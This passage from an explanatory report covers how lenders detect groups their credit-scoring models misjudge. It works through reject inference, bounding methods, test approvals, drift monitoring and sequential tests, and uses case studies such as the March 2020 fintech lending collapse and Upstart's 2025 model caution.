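Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that the method would earn a lender $2.97 more per loan, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the loan when a borrower defaults. In their simulations, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selective labels, but it helped only when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants. The invented lender approves 60%, although the simulations assumed that just 30% of applicants were good risks.

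The method probably wouldn't help the emigrants. The isolation forest might discard their files as too unfamiliar, and this filtering step contributed most to the method's gains. If any of their files remained, a model that has learned to treat dormant files as risky would either leave them unlabelled or label them as defaults, which would strengthen the original mistake.

The economist James Heckman developed a technique that models approval and default together, so that unrecorded facts can influence both. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, it beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the underwriting model's decisions. When decisions closely followed the model, Heckman's technique predicted very poorly. It may therefore suit a lender with many human underwriters better than one that decides automatically.

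### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues also use estimated outcomes to measure how well an existing model performs. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, starts with a probability of default for each declined applicant, usually taken from the lender's current or previous model. The program draws a random outcome for each person from that probability, combines these outcomes with the real ones for approved borrowers, and calculates AUC or any other measure. It repeats these steps until the average result settles.

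On the random sample from Monedo, this worked much better than measuring performance on approved loans alone. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011, and the typical error in the estimated default rate among the safest applicants fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers then simulated a lender that used the estimates to choose how many applicants to approve. The lender gained $29.27 per loan from the better estimates, about ten times the gain from self-learning. Both gains were calculated from Monedo's default data and assumed loan amounts and interest rates, so they aren't profits Monedo actually earned.

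In simulations, the method's estimates were closer to the truth than those from approved loans alone, even when its starting probabilities were badly distorted. A lender that wants to know its model's overall performance therefore has good reason to use this method.

However, it cannot find the emigrants if the starting probabilities come from the model being examined. Each draw would label about 124 of the 800 declined emigrants as defaulters, the number the model predicts, so the model would appear well calibrated for them.

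Running the evaluation again with a different assumption would at least show how much money depends on that assumption. By the profit figures the lender used to set its cutoff, approving all 800 emigrants for loans of $5,000 would lose $132,000 a year if 15.5% of them defaulted, and earn $96,000 a year if 6% did. The evaluation gives no evidence about which default rate is right.

### Limits instead of estimates

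*Hidden Tails* avoids choosing a single value for the missing default rate. It sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how far the odds of default may differ between declined and approved applicants with the same recorded details. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. With Γ = 2, for example, the odds among declined applicants can be at most twice, and at least half, the odds among approved ones. If approved applicants default at rate p, the possible rates among declined applicants run from

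p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) to Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

The paper uses this limit to bound a model's largest errors across all applicants, but a lender can also apply it directly to one group's default rate. Among approved emigrants, p is 6%, so the odds are 0.064. With Γ = 1.5, the odds for declined emigrants are at most 0.096, which is a default rate of 8.7%, and their lowest possible default rate is 4.1%. Both rates are below the 10% cutoff, so the lender should approve the declined emigrants if it accepts that limit. With Γ = 2, the range is 3.1% to 11.3%, which includes the cutoff, so the lender can't tell from this range whether to approve them.

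The lender can also work backwards from a default rate to the difference between declined and approved emigrants that it implies. For the declined emigrants' default rate to reach 10%, their odds of default would have to be 1.74 times those of the approved emigrants. For the model's prediction of 15.5% to be right, their odds would have to be 2.87 times as high as the approved emigrants'. Staff who know the group may find it easier to judge whether a difference that large is plausible than to guess a default rate.

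These ranges assume the approved emigrants' default rate is exactly 6%, but that figure comes from 12 defaults among 200 loans. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The last column of the table shows the results of applying each limit to both ends of that interval.

| Γ | Range if the 6% is exact | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
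| 1.5 | 4.1% to 8.7% | 2.3% to 14.5% |
| 2 | 3.1% to 11.3% | 1.8% to 18.5% |
| 3 | 2.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 25.4% |

Once the lender allows for chance, one year of data on approved emigrants isn't enough to justify approving the rest, even if the lender assumes that both groups are equally risky. The lender would need data on about 3,100 approved emigrants, more than 15 years' worth, to bring the whole range for Γ = 1.5 below 10%.

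The calculation also assumes that "returning emigrant" is the only detail that matters. The model rated the approved emigrants' files more favorably than the declined ones, and part of that difference may reflect real risk. *Hidden Tails* points out that a limit may hold for a group's average but fail for smaller groups within it. Emigrants who spent fifteen years abroad could exceed the limit even if emigrants as a whole do not.

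The results depend on choosing a reasonable Γ. The paper suggests asking experts for a range of plausible default rates. If approved applicants default at a rate of 10% and an expert thinks similar declined applicants would default at a rate between 5% and 20%, the smallest Γ that covers the range is 2.25. A small random sample of declined applicants whose outcomes the lender can learn would be a firmer basis for choosing Γ.

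In an experiment on 53,367 Lending Club loans, the author hid about 55% of the known outcomes in a way that made the true Γ equal to 3, then calculated ranges for each model's average error on its worst-predicted loans. The ranges contained the true value in 19 or 20 of every 20 trials when they used the correct Γ and allowed for chance, but never when Γ was too low (below 2) and they made no allowance for chance.

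Calculating limits of this kind requires some approved applicants. Of the Lending Club applications in the paper, 180,903 (46%) had credit scores below 660, and none became loans. The paper can estimate default rates for these applicants only by extending a pattern found among borrowers with higher scores, and it labels the results as extrapolation.

Even so, the estimates suggest that a lender who compares models only on approved loans can pick a worse one. Of the three models, one had the smallest average error on the worst-predicted 5% of approved loans, at 0.66 compared with 0.80 for the next best. When the author estimated the same measure for all applicants, assuming Γ = 1, that model came last, at 0.81 compared with 0.73 for the best.

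### Repayment on loans from other lenders

Some declined applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record how they repay. Blattner and Nelson used this kind of evidence. If the law and the applicants' consent allow it, a lender can buy later bureau records for people it declined and look for loans of similar size taken out soon after the decline.

Suppose 300 of the 800 declined emigrants get a comparable loan within three months, and 18 of them (6%) default within a year. The 95% confidence interval is 3.8% to 9.3%, so the lender has reasonable evidence that those 300 belong below its cutoff. It has no direct evidence about the other 500, who may have been refused again. With Γ = 2, the default rate among those 500 could be as high as 11.3%, which would make the average for all 800 9.3%. Before the lender had the bureau records, that average could have been as high as 11.3% under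 the same limit. Because of sampling error, the true average could still be above 10%, but the range is now much narrower.

The lender has to check that the loans declined applicants took elsewhere are comparable to its own. A more expensive loan is harder to repay, so defaults on it may overstate the risk of a cheaper one. Defaults on a loan secured on a car may understate the risk of an unsecured loan, because the borrower would lose the car by defaulting. A credit bureau may also record only serious arrears, while the lender counts any failure to repay as agreed.

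Many declined applicants never get another loan. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007), which reports an experiment in South Africa, found that applicants who remained declined did not simply replace the loan by borrowing elsewhere. Applicants whom the lender randomly picked for a second chance were 7.9 percentage points more likely to have a bureau score a year later than those who remained declined. Bureau records therefore contain less about people whom every lender refuses, and a hidden edge case may well be such a group.

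In the results for Monedo, labelling declined applicants by their bureau scores produced a slightly worse model than ignoring those applicants. A bureau score is another prediction, and it can be wrong about dormant files in the same way as the lender. The lender should look for actual repayments and defaults instead.

If records are expensive, the lender can choose which to buy. *Hidden Tails* ranks people by the width of the range of their possible default rates, multiplied by how much the model's error would change if they defaulted instead of repaying, and divided by the cost of finding out. In the Lending Club experiment, using this ranking to reveal about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the uncertainty about the largest errors, while choosing at random removed 16%.

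Choosing the people whose predictions were closest to 50% removed none, because a prediction near 50% is about equally wrong whether the person repays or defaults. The author had hidden outcomes that all already existed, so the figures don't show how well the ranking would work for applicants who never got a loan.

### A South African lender's test approvals

A test approval is a loan granted to an applicant the model would decline, to learn whether the applicant repays. Karlan and Zinman ran an experiment with a lender that made small loans to low-income workers. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Between September and November 2004, more than 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches. Staff approved about 1,700 of them, clearly refused 705 for reasons such as suspected fraud or heavy debt, and classed the other 787 as marginal.

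Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for approval, with a one-in-two chance for those with better credit scores and a one-in-four chance for those with worse scores. Branch managers made the final decisions, and because their pay depended partly on loan performance, they lent to only 53% of the 325.

Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the 172 resulting loans and 76.4% of 1,405 ordinary loans to new customers. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that the test loans were profitable, though less so than ordinary ones. Most of these loans ran for four months at an annual rate of about 200%, so a bank charging typical bank rates could not afford this many defaults.

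The experiment showed managers whether staff should approve more marginal applicants. It is weaker evidence about declined applicants in general, because staff excluded the 705 they thought worst and then turned down nearly half of those the software chose. If the invented lender let staff select among the emigrants in the same way, it would learn mainly about emigrants whose explanations persuaded staff. The lender should require staff to approve the randomly chosen applicants, except in cases of fraud or unaffordable debt, and should leave test loans out of staff bonus calculations.

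The lender can give applicants different chances of selection as long as it records them. When it calculates the group's default rate, it should count a borrower selected with a one-in-four chance as four people and one selected with a one-in-two chance as two. Otherwise, applicants with better scores will be overrepresented in the results.

### What a test of the emigrants would cost

Suppose the invented lender grants 100 loans of $5,000 to declined emigrants chosen at random. To be cautious, it assumes it will lose 80% of the amount on each default, rather than the 60% it used to set its cutoff. At their true default rate, about six borrowers default and the lender loses $24,000. If the model were right, an average of 15.5 would default, for a loss of $62,000. Each loan also earns $300 after running costs, or $30,000 in total. The lender would therefore gain $6,000 if it is right that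 the model overstates these applicants' risk, and lose $32,000 if the model is correct.

The model predicts 15.5 defaults in 100 loans, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so six defaults would be good evidence against its prediction. They would not prove that emigrants belong below the cutoff, because a group with a true default rate of 10% would average ten defaults, with a standard deviation of three, and could easily have six.

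With 225 loans, the expected gap between a 6% rate and a 10% rate is two standard deviations. But actual results vary, so a test of that size would have only about an even chance of showing a gap that large. For a four-in-five chance, the lender needs about 400 loans, half of one year's declined emigrants. Expected credit losses would be $96,000, against $120,000 in earnings.

These calculations assume that the lender already suspects its model is wrong about emigrants. Without that suspicion, it might approve a random 1% of all 40,000 declined applications. Only eight of those 400 loans would go to emigrants, and probably at most one of the eight would default. To include 100 emigrants, the lender would have to approve 5,000 declined applicants, many of whom the model had judged correctly.

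A small random sample is still useful for checking the model as a whole and for choosing Γ, but concentrating test approvals on unusual files works better for finding unnamed groups. Half of the 1,100 declined applications flagged by the lender's novelty score came from emigrants, so 200 test loans drawn at random from those applications would include about 100 to emigrants.

### Letting an algorithm choose the test approvals

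Statisticians study the same dilemma as the bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary lending as the "greedy" strategy, because the lender always picks the applicants who look best on current evidence.

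One alternative, Thompson sampling, makes decisions with a randomly drawn version of the model. The more uncertain an estimate is, the more it varies between draws. Suppose the lender estimates the declined emigrants' default rate at 15.5%, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. About one draw in twelve would be below 10%, and the lender would approve emigrants in those rounds. If they repaid, its estimate would fall and it would approve them more often.

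Another, information-directed sampling, compares what the lender expects to lose by approving an applicant with how much the outcome would improve the model.

Kiatsupaibul and colleagues tested these strategies in simulations with 100 applicants and ten loans per round. About 27% of applicants would default, and the lender earned 0.2 for each repaid loan and lost 0.8 for each default. When all applicants followed one pattern, the greedy strategy did best, because new applicants kept bringing new information. With four groups that followed different patterns, the greedy strategy settled too early on the wrong groups, and both alternatives earned more.

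The result reversed when repayment followed a pattern too complicated for the lender's logistic regression to represent. The greedy strategy then did best again, although no strategy made a profit. Extra exploration wastes money if the model can't learn from the results.

The simulated lender knew which of the four groups each applicant belonged to and learned every outcome before the next round. The invented lender has no field that identifies emigrants and waits twelve months for outcomes. Thompson sampling would also rarely test a group if the model's estimate for it were wrong but had a small standard deviation. If the standard deviation in the emigrant example were one percentage point instead of four, a draw would almost never fall below 10%. A fixed random test is simpler to analyse and doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

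### Harm to borrowers

The main ethical objection to test approvals is that the lender lends to people it expects to struggle. A default can damage a borrower's credit record and lead to debt collection or a court case. Borrowers did not fully repay about 49 of the 172 South African test loans, and about 1,300 of the 1,967 people Monedo approved at random fell at least three months behind.

Karlan and Zinman tracked the applicants as well as the loans. A survey firm interviewed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later, without telling them about the experiment. Applicants selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be employed than those who stayed declined, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Because only about half of those selected received a loan, the effect on actual borrowers was probably about twice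 as large.

Those selected had worse mental health, particularly the women, though the difference across the whole sample could have been due to chance. Their credit bureau scores two years later showed no sign of lasting damage.

This is good evidence that loans to marginal applicants can help them on average, even at very high interest rates. But everyone in the experiment had a confirmed job when they applied, and staff had screened out the worst risks. An average benefit also doesn't help the borrowers who default. The case for testing emigrants rests more on their expected default rate. If the suspicion is right, 94 of every 100 get a loan they can repay and would otherwise have been refused. Lending to people the model predicts will default is much harder to justify when the lender has no reason to doubt the model.

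Consent is also a problem. The South African applicants did not know that the decision was partly random, and some may have taken approval to mean the lender thought they could afford the loan. The invented lender could tell applicants that it is approving some people outside its usual rules and that they can refuse. This might change who accepts, but the lender could record refusals and account for them.

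The lender can also limit the harm from these test loans. It should check each applicant's income and existing debts as usual, so that it overrides only the model's predicted default rate. Smaller loans would reduce the damage from a default, but people may repay $1,000 more reliably than $5,000, which would make the results less informative. The lender shouldn't charge test borrowers more than ordinary ones, because higher payments could cause some of the defaults it wants to measure. It can decide in advance how many defaults would end the test. Since defaults take months to appear, that rule helps only if the lender spreads the loans out, for example by granting 25 each quarter.

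If a test borrower has trouble repaying, the lender can offer lower payments or write off part of the debt. But if it hid the missed payments from the credit bureau, the next lender would see a clean file and could underestimate the borrower's risk, as the invented lender does with payment-holiday borrowers.

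## Monitoring a live model before defaults arrive

Slice searches and test approvals both depend on repayment outcomes, which take twelve months to arrive. The invented lender's model decides another 100,000 applications in that time, so the lender also needs earlier signals. These are much better at showing that something has changed than at revealing an error that was there from the start, because a group the model has always misjudged produces roughly the same figures every month.

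### What the lender knows at each stage

| Time since decision | New evidence | Returning emigrants | Payment-holiday borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Recorded fields, predicted default rates, approvals | Long gaps in credit activity, mostly declined | Ordinary files, approved as low risks |
| One month | Overrides, complaints, credit-file disputes | Underwriters' notes about time abroad, a few complaints | Very little, since they got their loans |
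| Three months | First missed payments | About 50 borrowers a quarter, too few to judge | More missed payments than their predictions imply |
| Twelve months | Defaults | 12 among 200 borrowers, nothing on the 800 declined | 60, where the model predicted 24 |

The approval rate is available on the first day, but it's very noisy for a small group. The lender receives about 83 applications a month from returning emigrants and approves 20% of them. The standard error of a month's approval rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 83), or 4.4 percentage points, so anything from 11% to 29% is normal. If a software change cut the true rate to 15%, the lender would need about six months of applications for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if it were already tracking emigrants separately. A steady 20% is also a problem, because the lender should be approving far more of these applicants.

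Even a small number of overrides can point to a group the model may be misjudging. Suppose the lender refers 5% of emigrants' applications to human underwriters, or 25 files in six months. If underwriters normally override one recommendation in ten, they should override two or three of these. If they override 18, and often mention years abroad in their notes, the lender has a new group to investigate. But someone has to sort the overrides by reason to notice the pattern, because about 15 more than usual would barely affect the total for all applicants.

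Complaints and disputes are more useful for their details than for their number. Three disputes about how one bureau handles dormant accounts may justify searching for other applicants with such accounts, even though three cases prove nothing about default rates.

First missed payments are the earliest evidence about repayment itself. Suppose borrowers with a predicted default rate of 4% normally have a 2% chance of missing a payment in their first three months, while payment-holiday borrowers have a 5% chance. Among the 300 payment-holiday loans made between January and June, the lender would expect six borrowers to miss a payment and would see about 15. A number that high would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. The lender would have these figures by the end of September, nine months before the same loans had full twelve-month outcomes. This would be convincing evidence for a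 group already on the lender's list, but not for one found by searching 30,000 slices.

An early missed payment can also mean different things for different groups. A returning emigrant with a new bank account might miss the first instalment because the direct debit wasn't set up properly, then pay on time for years. The lender should treat early missed payments as a reason to look more closely, and wait for later payments before changing the model.

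### Changes in who applies and in what their details mean

Drift is a change over time in who applies, or in how applicants' recorded details relate to repayment. The two kinds need different evidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the first covariate drift and the second real concept drift, and adds a third, a change in the overall rate of the outcome.

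A rise in returning emigrants from 1% to 3% of applications would be drift in who applies. The model would be just as wrong about each emigrant as before, but it would refuse 2,256 creditworthy emigrants a year instead of 752. The lender could see this change at once if it recorded a field that identified returning emigrants.

The same application details can come to indicate a different risk of default. Suppose a large factory is about to close. Many of its workers will soon be out of work, but they apply with the same incomes and years of service as last year's applicants from the factory, most of whom repaid. Nothing else in their applications distinguishes the two groups.

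Some changes combine the two. When lenders stop reporting paused payments as missed, credit files look cleaner and a clean file becomes weaker evidence of reliability. A lender that monitored only its applicants' details would see what looked like an improvement.

Solozobov tested how much monitoring can detect without outcomes by introducing artificial drift into about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset and withholding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect signals detected every case of drift that altered the transactions' recorded details, but none that altered only how those details related to fraud. This is one researcher's preprint, and it studies fraud rather than loan default, but the second result also follows from logic, because no calculation that uses only the recorded details can reveal a change that leaves them looking the same.

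Monitoring can also raise false alarms about harmless drift. For example, a marketing campaign might bring in more pensioners, whom the model judges well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) explains that methods built to detect any shift in the data also react to harmless ones. It proposes tracking disagreement between models instead, and proves that this can detect deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change. But models trained on the same records may all misjudge emigrants in the same way, in which case they wouldn't disagree.

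### The population stability index

Lenders usually measure drift in who applies with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a field into bands and compares each band's share of applications now with its share in an earlier reference period:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is band j's earlier share and Pⱼ is its current share. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, in which a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial change.

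Suppose the lender has a field that identifies returning emigrants perfectly, and their share triples from 1% to 3%. The index is:

(0.03 − 0.01) × ln(0.03 / 0.01) + (0.97 − 0.99) × ln(0.97 / 0.99) = 0.022

That is far below the alert at 0.10. Emigrants would have to exceed 6% of applications to reach it, and 11% to reach 0.25.

In practice, the lender has no such field, so the emigrants would be mixed with other applicants. If they all fall in the top tenth of applicants by months since last credit activity, tripling their share increases that band from 10% to 11.8% of applications, and the index reaches only 0.003.

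The customary thresholds ignore sample size. Of 8,333 applications a month, the lender would expect 83 from emigrants, with a standard deviation of nine, but would now receive 250. That is 18 standard deviations above the expected number, yet the index is too low to count as a substantial change. In small samples, chance alone can raise the index. If a branch receives 100 applications a month and the lender divides a field into ten bands, the index will average about 0.09 even if the applicant population hasn't changed.

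*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* points out that the index values that can arise by chance depend on both the sample size and the number of bands. It also notes that the index becomes infinite if a category appears in one period but not the other, as would happen if one applicant entered a new occupation code. For small groups, a count with a standard deviation is more useful if the lender knows what to count.

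The approval rate across the whole portfolio has the same weakness. Tripling the number of emigrants would lower the overall rate from 60% to 59.2%. The standard error for one month is about half a percentage point, so the fall would look like ordinary variation.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate a model's current accuracy before any outcomes arrive. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its own predictions. If a lender approves a group of borrowers who each have a 4% predicted chance of default, the model's average confidence that they will repay is 96%. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) lists this average as one estimate of accuracy, along with two refinements.

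One refinement compares the model's current average confidence with its average on older data, and treats a drop as a loss of accuracy. The other learns a threshold from cases with known outcomes. Suppose 95% of last year's approved borrowers repaid, and 95% of all those approved had predicted default rates below 9%. The threshold is then 9%. If 93% of this month's approved borrowers fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 93%.

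None of these methods would detect the model's error about payment-holiday borrowers. The model's average confidence for this group is 96%, its predictions are well below the threshold, and both figures stay the same from month to month, but only 90% of these borrowers repay. The estimates are reliable only if the model's probabilities are right, which is what the lender wants to check. Solozobov makes this objection to confidence-based performance estimation, a widely used method whose results typically become too optimistic when the relationship between applicants' details and outcomes changes.

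Importance weighting instead uses the outcomes of older loans, giving more weight to those that resemble current applications. If payment-holiday borrowers double from 1% to 2% of approved loans, each of their older loans counts twice. The 600 older loans then stand for 1,200 current ones, with 120 defaults where the model predicts 48. This would be a useful warning, but the method needs a field that separates payment-holiday borrowers from others and enough older loans with known outcomes.

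A third approach is to train a separate model to predict the underwriting model's accuracy. Before launch, developers create many altered versions of past data, for example with more young applicants or with missing incomes. They measure the underwriting model's accuracy on each version and train the separate model to recognise the circumstances in which accuracy falls. After launch, it estimates accuracy from current applications. The estimate can be badly wrong if applications change in a way that developers never simulated.

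*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes these methods and notes that most of them assume only the mix of applicants has changed, so that applicants with the same details still have the same chance of the outcome. That assumption is false in the factory example. Importance weighting would give a lot of weight to last year's factory workers, most of whom repaid, so the model would still appear accurate. Only new outcomes, or a person who had heard about the closure, could correct that estimate.

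### Tests that a lender can check every day

Once outcomes start to arrive, the lender will want to check them often. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the lender runs it once. If the lender repeats it every working day for a year on the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 40%.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks. One simple version works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the model predicts a 4% default rate for a slice and an analyst suspects that the true rate is 10%. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and updates it as each loan's outcome arrives:

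1. If the borrower defaults, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.10 / 0.04, which is 2.5.
2. If the borrower repays, the analyst multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.96, which is 0.9375.
3. If the score ever reaches 20, the analyst raises an alarm.

If the model is right, the score does not grow on average, because the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2.5 + 0.96 × 0.9375 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how often the analyst checks it.

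If the true rate is 10%, the score typically reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 90 loans. The lender makes 50 loans a month to payment-holiday borrowers, so it would have enough loans within two months but would need another twelve months to learn their outcomes. If it instead tested for missed payments in the first three months, with an expected rate of 2% and a suspected rate of 5%, it would need about 180 loans. It would make those in under four months and have the results by about month seven, half the time the other test takes. To watch 20 slices with the same overall chance of a false alarm, the lender could raise the threshold from 20 to 400, which roughly doubles the number of loans required.

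Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed a more general test, which *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) summarises. It measures an average loss, such as the default rate. The test raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average loss since monitoring began exceeds an upper limit on the normal loss by more than a tolerance the lender has chosen. The lender calculates the upper limit from older loans.

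Suppose 5% of the lender's 60,000 older loans defaulted. If the lender accepts a 2.5% chance that its upper limit on the older loans' underlying default rate is too low, a standard formula puts that limit at 5.55%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds when the lower limit on the new loans' default rate exceeds 6.55%. If 8% of new loans have defaulted and the margin for chance is 1.2 points, the lower limit is 6.8%, so the alarm sounds. The margin is wide enough to cover every check the lender might make, so the probability of any false alarm stays below a set figure without assumptions about how applicants might change.

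This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how long the test takes to detect a real problem. The test averages all losses since monitoring began, so a problem that starts late takes time to show. If the default rate were 5% for two years and then jumped to 10%, the average would take another eleven months of outcomes to exceed 6.55%, even if the test made no allowance for chance. The test also can't detect an error already present in the older loans. If payment-holiday borrowers have always defaulted at 10%, the test treats that rate as normal for them.

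The newest version reduces the number of true outcomes the test needs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few cases whose outcomes are known with many whose outcomes another model has guessed. They use the known cases to correct the guesses:

estimated loss = η × (guessed loss on unchecked cases) + (true loss on checked cases) − η × (guessed loss on checked cases)

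The number η (eta) determines how much the estimate relies on the guesses. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the checked cases. If the lender chooses η before seeing the current data, the estimate has no systematic error, even if the guesses are poor. Good guesses make the estimate more precise, so the test can detect a problem sooner.

The method needs some true outcomes in every round, so it is hard to use for loan defaults. This month's loans won't have twelve-month outcomes for a year. It suits a language model that extracts incomes from payslips much better, since staff can check the answers the same day. Suppose a second tool also reads the payslips and disagrees with the first on 6% of 2,000 unchecked documents. Staff check another 100 and find that the first tool got five wrong and the two tools disagreed on seven. With η at 1, the estimated error rate is 6% + 5% − 7%, or 4%.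 Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language-model and telecommunications tasks and report faster detection than with existing methods.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an earlier method that needs no new outcomes. Zhang and colleagues object that tests of this kind typically need many cases and fill in the missing outcomes by assuming the deployed model is calibrated in some way, which is hard to verify. A lender looking for groups its model misjudges has particular reason to doubt that assumption.

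### Small-business lending in March 2020

Early signals can be hard to interpret even when they cover a whole portfolio rather than a few hundred people, as two episodes show. The first is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when online lending to American small businesses shrank within weeks.

Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, studied a platform that connected small businesses with dozens of online lenders. In March 2020, the platform received twice as many applications as a year earlier, and applicants' credit scores had not fallen. But the probability that an applicant with given pre-pandemic characteristics received an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. By the last week of March, the number of funded loans was 80.3% lower than in February.

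A monitoring report on applicants' details would have been misleading, because the businesses looked as creditworthy as before on paper just before lockdowns cut many of their revenues. This was an enormous drift in the relationship between applicants' details and their risk of default.

The fall in approvals is harder to explain. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025), the published version of the research, concludes that the lenders' models had become unreliable because nothing in their training data resembled the pandemic. The lenders seem to have kept using the models unadjusted until they recognised the problem, and then stopped lending. The terms of the loans they offered depended very little on the applicant's exposure to the pandemic, and they did not shift towards applicants with higher credit scores. Banks, which often also know their borrowers personally,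 continued to lend.

However, a November 2022 revision of the earlier paper attributed the fall mainly to a shortage of funds. Online lenders rely on credit lines and loan sales, which can dry up when existing loans lose value. One piece of evidence was that lenders with the riskiest borrowers tended to leave first. More cautious lenders also kept making offers to applicants whom less cautious lenders had turned down, the reverse of what usually happens. Lenders answered applications at least as quickly as before, so a backlog wasn't the cause.

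The two explanations can both be partly true. A lender that distrusts its model or runs out of money stops making offers, and it need not change its prices first. Comparisons between lenders support the funding shortage more directly, but model failure better explains why offers barely changed in response to such an obvious new risk. A sudden fall in approval rates may have nothing to do with the applicants or the model, so the lender should record changes in funding and policy alongside the model's results.

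### Upstart's third quarter of 2025

Upstart runs an American lending marketplace that arranges loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Over 90% of the loans involve no human intervention. In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart received more than two million applications, the most in over three years. But the share that became loans fell from 23.9% in the previous quarter to 20.6%, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). At the earlier rate, the same applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans than the 428,000 it arranged.

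The company attributed most of the fall to its model, which had reacted to signs of economic stress. Upstart publishes a simplified version of its reading of the economy as the Upstart Macro Index. A value of 1.25 means economic conditions have raised defaults 25% above a long-run baseline (Upstart, 2026). The index rose by almost 0.2 during the quarter before falling back. The model responded by approving fewer people, charging slightly higher interest rates and sometimes offering smaller loans.

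Upstart's leaders defended this response but conceded that it may have gone too far. The company's results announcement (Upstart, 2025) described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". On the call with investors, chief executive David Girouard repeated the claim but said the model was "maybe overreacting", which he argued was better than reacting too little. He declined to call the response a false negative, which would mean that the model had overestimated the risk, but Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, then said that with hindsight "you could call that a bit of a false negative".

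The claims are compatible if the company designed the model to react quickly, because it would then rely on a small amount of recent data. The invented lender makes 5,000 loans a month, and about 125 of those borrowers miss an early payment, with a standard deviation of 11. If the lender scaled all its predicted default rates in proportion to the latest month's count, chance alone would typically move them up or down by about 9%. In a month when they rose by that much, it would decline everyone whose prediction had been between 9.2% and 10%, although nothing about those applicants had changed.

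Gu said some of Upstart's reaction came from this kind of sampling error, and that the company had since found ways to cut the error by about half. Averaging over more months would also reduce it, but would make the model slower to respond to a real downturn.

American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's shares fell 14.8% after the call and that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation "confusing" and at odds with the wider market. In April 2026, an investor sued, alleging that the company had calibrated the model too conservatively. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes this as at least the second securities suit over Upstart's risk algorithms.

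It is unclear how much of the caution was a human decision. Girouard told investors that "we don't overrule the model", while Gu said on the same call that the company was "knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) cites the second remark against the company. A lender could at least answer this question later if it logged who changed a model's settings, when and why.

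Upstart cited the strong repayment of its loans as evidence that the model was working. But approved borrowers would be expected to repay well whether the model was rightly cautious or too cautious. Later readings of the index cannot settle the question either, because the company calculates it from loans it arranged. The index stood at 1.46 in April 2026, within its range since May 2025, according to Upstart (2026). To learn whether the model was right to turn away so many more applicants that summer, Upstart would need to know how those people repaid other lenders, or to have approved some of them at random.

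## Referring applications to human underwriters and correcting the model

Upstart's chief executive told investors that the company doesn't overrule its model. A lender that allows overrides can correct a mistake on the day someone applies, but only if its underwriters judge that applicant better than the model does. Research on whether lending underwriters can do this is mixed.

### A randomised comparison in car lending

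The strongest evidence against human review comes from an experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders. In 2013, the lender introduced an automated system that decided applications without human help, and randomly assigned each application to the system or to an underwriter. The experiment covered about two million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that, in relative terms, the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans. In conference slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the gap in default rates at 1.6 percentage points, which implies that about 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted.

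Underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The researchers measured complexity by how hard it was to predict default, and suggested thin credit files and low incomes as possible causes. Their result suggests that people are bad at weighing recorded figures that give an unclear picture. It is weaker evidence against referring applicants whose records omit the deciding fact, because the study did not look at them separately.

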